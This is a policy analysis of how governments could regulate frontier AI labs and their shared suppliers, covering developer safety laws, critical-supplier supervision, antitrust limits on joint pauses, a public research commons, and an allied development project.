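Governments can also impose the same duties on every company that matters for safety, without intervening in shareholdings or contracts. A law that binds every frontier lab applies to Anthropic whether Google owns 13% of it or nothing, without anyone having to prove that Google controls it. Because there is no single chokepoint, such a rule has to keep working when any one company refuses to cooperate, fails, or captures the people meant to check it. Binding duties on developers come closest to meeting this requirement, although the current ones demand fairly little. Joint pledges to slow down are furthest from meeting it, because one refusal can undo them.

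### Duties on each developer

The EU and three American states have laws of this kind.

| Law | Developers with the heaviest duties | Incident reports | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Without undue delay | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
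| California SB 53 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Within 72 hours | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

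The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so they cover practically every major lab in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. All three make large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. If an incident in Illinois poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another safety authority within 24 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

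Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit. DLA Piper (2026) found that no other American AI law had such a requirement when the Illinois law passed in July 2026. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and must report whether the developer substantially complied, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law lists topics the developer's framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). However, the developer hires the auditor and writes the framework, so a lab that set itself a lenient limit for dangerous capabilities could still pass.

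The fines are also small for a large lab. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a repeat violation as $3 million. At its October sales rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 20 minutes. The EU's 3% fine would be about $2.4 billion on a year of sales at that rate.

None of these laws puts duties on a company for owning part of a lab or renting it machines. Google is covered because it trains Gemini, and Amazon would be covered for any model of its own that crossed the threshold. When deciding who is covered, California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates only where one company controls the other or a third party controls both, so a minority investor's revenue can be left out. A young lab with little revenue could therefore avoid the heaviest duties even if Amazon owned a fifth of it and paid for all its compute.

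The European Commission has stronger powers than the states. It can demand documents, test a model, tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the AI Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and a lab might keep its most dangerous model for internal research.

In the United States, one proposed federal framework would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that CAISI couldn't block a release and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement wouldn't restrain them if CAISI were understaffed. The institute also warns that vague terms such as "critical safety incident" are hard to enforce. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials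 still hadn't settled which incidents count.

If one lab closes or refuses to comply with laws like these, the others are still bound by them. Capture is a greater danger, particularly if several labs hire the same auditor. The main weakness is that a determined lab could pay an American fine and keep breaking the law.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a stronger penalty. Governments could let companies accumulate large stocks of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight, and could eventually require approval before a frontier training run. Companies that refused would be at a serious disadvantage, but enforcement would depend on the chip suppliers.

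### How bank regulators supervise shared suppliers

Banks already rely on the same few technology companies. Each bank can prepare for its own cloud provider to fail, but not for every other bank losing the same provider on the same day. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that, without more direct oversight, this shared reliance could threaten financial stability, as HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) recounts.

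Under a 2023 law, the UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury doesn't have to show that the supplier controls a bank, dominates a market or has done anything wrong. It designated four companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, effective 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026).

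The rules in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) require a designated supplier to:

- send regulators a self-assessment within three months, and then every year;
- map the people, systems and subcontractors behind each critical service;
- test within a year, and at least yearly after that, whether those services would survive a severe but plausible disruption;
- report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers;
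- plan how customers could recover their data and move elsewhere if a service ended.

The tests must assume that something has already gone wrong, so a supplier can't pass by arguing that the failure is unlikely. Regulators can also order a supplier to do something or stop doing it. They can demand information from companies in its group and from owners whose shares give them influence over it. If Parliament applied such a regime to Anthropic, the regulators might be able to demand information from Amazon, although Amazon's lack of voting rights could give it grounds to object.

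The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025 its regulators designated 19 technology suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the finance industry (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). They started with the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep, then assessed how critical each supplier was and how easily customers could replace it (EIOPA, *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

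EU regulators have more power to get information from suppliers than to change what suppliers do. Under the European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), a supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection can face a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily turnover. The fines can run for at most six months, so they can't exceed roughly half a percent of a year's sales. A supplier doesn't face these fines for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, a separate article of the same European Union (2022) law lets national authorities make banks suspend their use of the supplier.

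Both regimes cover only financial services. Amazon has to plan for an outage that would hit British banks, but not for one that would hit Anthropic. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. After the July designations, the committee said specific AI firms might need to be designated as banks used AI more, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The British regime is too new to have a track record, and the four suppliers have until July 2027 to complete their first tests.

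### A version for compute and evaluation firms

A regulator that wanted to copy this for frontier AI would first need a register of contracts. Cloud providers would have to list their own suppliers, or the regulator wouldn't notice when two providers leased machines from the same company. The regulator could also use the register to work out a lab's total compute, which no single supplier can see.

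The criteria for designation would also have to change, to include whether one supplier's failure or mistake could affect safety at several labs at once. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would be obvious candidates. The definition would also need to cover equipment lessors such as Broadcom and firms that test models, since a rule written only for cloud providers would miss them.

Bank regulators want services to continue, whereas an AI regulator might need to stop a dangerous training run. Exit plans designed for banks could make things worse by helping a lab move the run to another supplier within days. AI rules would therefore need to let the regulator give every supplier the same order at once. They would also have to protect suppliers from being sued for obeying, because most of Anthropic's big cloud contracts are hard for either side to cancel.

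Regulators would need a way to check what suppliers reported. Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. If 10% of a data centre's chips were on such a run and the method worked perfectly, testing 20 chips would catch at least one of them 88% of the time. If only 1% were, it would take about 200 tests to do nearly as well. The checks would have to cover every large supplier, or a lab could use one that was exempt.

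A regulator could run the equivalent of a disruption test on an evaluation firm by giving it a model with a hidden flaw that the regulator already knows about. A good score would be only modestly reassuring. An evaluator that found all 20 planted flaws could still be missing up to about 14% of similar flaws, at the usual 95% confidence level, and it might do worse on flaws that nobody had thought to plant. An evaluator that discovers a fault in one of its tests should have to tell the regulator and every lab that relied on the test, even if its contracts promise confidentiality.

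Congress could start from a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, according to DLA Piper. Licensing could set a minimum standard, but it could also drive out small evaluators that can't afford the paperwork, leaving labs to share even fewer evaluators.

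This approach is best at handling a supplier's failure because it makes everyone prepare for one. Refusal is harder to handle. Regulators can credibly threaten to order banks off a cloud provider when the banks have alternatives, but ordering five labs to stop using Nvidia could halt much of the field. A British-style power to give direct orders would be more useful than the EU's recommendations. Capture would be most dangerous at the licensing body, because a lax standard there would affect every lab. Requiring a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the lab, would provide some protection.

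### What the companies have promised

After Anthropic committed in September 2026 to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a lab could see problems during training that an annual auditor would find months later. But the lab would control their access and could end the arrangement if it disliked their findings. If OpenAI did so, Anthropic's evaluators could continue their work, so one lab's withdrawal would do less damage to this kind of promise than to an agreement to slow down.

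Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord later that month, NDTV Profit reported. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Nvidia is the main chip designer, but Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, didn't sign, though they supply compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 came from employees, so it binds no company. More than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. They mostly wanted the option of slowing down, and Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

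Labs are racing each other, and American officials fear that a slowdown at home would give China the lead. A lot of money is also at stake, since about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Even labs that trusted each other might not be legally allowed to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright whatever their purpose, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the form of such an agreement, because competitors promise each other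 to stop developing and releasing products.

Felstead tests this against a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If one fails, its developer pauses, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

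| Version | What each lab does | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Signs its own contract with an auditor that can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Promises the other labs that it will pause | High, because a court might see a plain limit on output |

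Labs would trust a pause more if it had written commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating. But those features would be strong evidence of an illegal agreement.

A court might not accept safety as a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by a society of engineers that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any deal. But few companies would want to be the test case, because they could face triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can act independently of the federal government.

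European law is somewhat more flexible. Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty bans anticompetitive agreements, but Article 101(3) can exempt one that brings real benefits, shares them fairly with consumers, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examined several kinds of safety cooperation under these rules and suggested ways to reduce the conflict between the two. The hardest condition for a long pause by every leading lab to meet would probably be leaving substantial competition in place.

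Milder cooperation is less risky. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also considers joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the three companies were sharing information about Chinese competitors that copy their models' outputs, through an industry non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum. The companies remained unsure what they could lawfully share, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. An August article in Just Security blamed antitrust fears for a lack of cooperation against such copying, but Bloomberg's report suggests that those fears limited cooperation without preventing it.

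It is hard to know how much of the labs' caution comes from concern about antitrust law. They also have commercial reasons to keep secrets and to keep training, and the law is an easy excuse. If the rules became clearer and the labs still didn't cooperate, that would suggest antitrust wasn't the main obstacle.

### An exemption that can't shelter a cartel

Labs could profit from a pause that did nothing for safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that they sell 100 million units of AI service a month at $10 each, and a new generation of models would push the price down to $6. Delaying those models by three months would bring in an extra $1.2 billion from the same sales. The labs would have a reason to find danger where there was none. That reason would be stronger for a company with a stake in a rival, because it would profit from the rival's sales as well as its own.

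Felstead opposes any general exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow one with conditions. In March he suggested in Lawfare that Congress could protect specific kinds of safety cooperation, perhaps on the model of the existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. For a pause, the conditions might be these:

- A public authority decides when a pause starts and ends, using published tests.
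- The pause covers only the dangerous capability or training run. Labs still compete on price and for customers with their existing models.
- Every lab at the frontier faces the same terms, and newcomers that pass the tests can continue.
- Labs send confidential results to the authority or a neutral evaluator, but not to each other.
- The exemption ends on a fixed date, and competition officials can see all the records.

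The first condition matters most because it takes the decision away from companies that would profit from the outcome. The newcomer rule matters nearly as much. Without it, established labs could define "safe" by a standard that only they could afford to meet.

The Justice Department and the FTC could provide part of this without Congress. According to the Mercatus Center, they asked for comments in February 2026 on new guidance to replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they issued in 2000 and later withdrew. The new guidance could explain when the agencies would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright, but it wouldn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

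A law requiring every lab to stop at a set danger level would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest answer and the least likely in the near term. The law would also bind an American lab that refused to stop voluntarily, but it wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which is why the Institute for Progress wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The danger of capture would move from the labs to the agency that decides when a pause begins. Published tests and a right of appeal to the courts would make favouritism easier to spot, but they could also slow an urgent order.

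### A public research commons

Governments could instead try to change who can do frontier research. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* for a research commons that would give scientists frontier-scale compute and access to leading models without requiring them to join a private lab. Public money, philanthropy and willing companies would fund it.

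Konwinski worries most that researchers increasingly need a lab's permission to work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy, reversed after criticism, that could silently worsen some answers when users appeared to be training competing models. He thinks safety depends on outsiders finding mistakes, so keeping researchers out could make AI more dangerous as well as less competitive.

A commons could give regulators experts who don't depend on the labs for money or access. It would also keep working if any one lab refused to help, at least for research on open models. It would still depend on the suppliers, because it would have to buy or rent the same chips as everyone else.

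Konwinski concedes that a commons won't match the largest labs' budgets. Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on compute, at the rate of the first half of 2026, so a commons with $1 billion a year would have less than 6% of that. Its budget might pay for very good evaluations and safety research, but probably not for a model that competed with the leaders. The commons would help outsiders check frontier labs but wouldn't do much to increase the number of labs. If it published models as capable as the leaders', it could also make misuse easier. Konwinski takes that risk seriously and doesn't favour openness at all costs.

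### One allied project

A much larger public project could deliberately create a chokepoint. Belfield considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies that would eventually absorb the remaining projects and conduct frontier training runs at one site. His list of possible corporate members includes Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which are already tied together.

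He ranks this against leaving development to private companies or having one country run it, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private companies | One country | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project comes first on five of the seven qualities and last on feasibility. These are Belfield's judgements, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate. The ranks also don't show how far apart the options are, and if the project has almost no chance of happening, its other rankings matter very little.

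His strongest argument is that several democratic governments could check each other. He describes chips that would start a training run only after all the parties had approved it cryptographically. Suppose five governments each have an independent 10% chance of approving a dangerous run. If all five must agree, the chance of approval is 0.001%. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe run, a safe run will be blocked 41% of the time. If approval requires any three of the five, both error rates are just under 1%.

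Those figures assume the governments err independently, which is doubtful if they all rely on American advice and the same evaluators. Votes also wouldn't stop the host country from seizing the machines. A fire, a theft of the model or a mistaken safety test at the single site could affect the whole Western frontier at once, whereas today a failure at one lab leaves several others running. An allied project would give governments a single place to act, but whoever captured it would gain the same power.

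Belfield would begin the transition with a pilot, increase investment gradually and bring in the remaining projects only later. Until then, the new project would be another well-funded competitor to the labs, which might speed up to stay ahead of it or to join on better terms.
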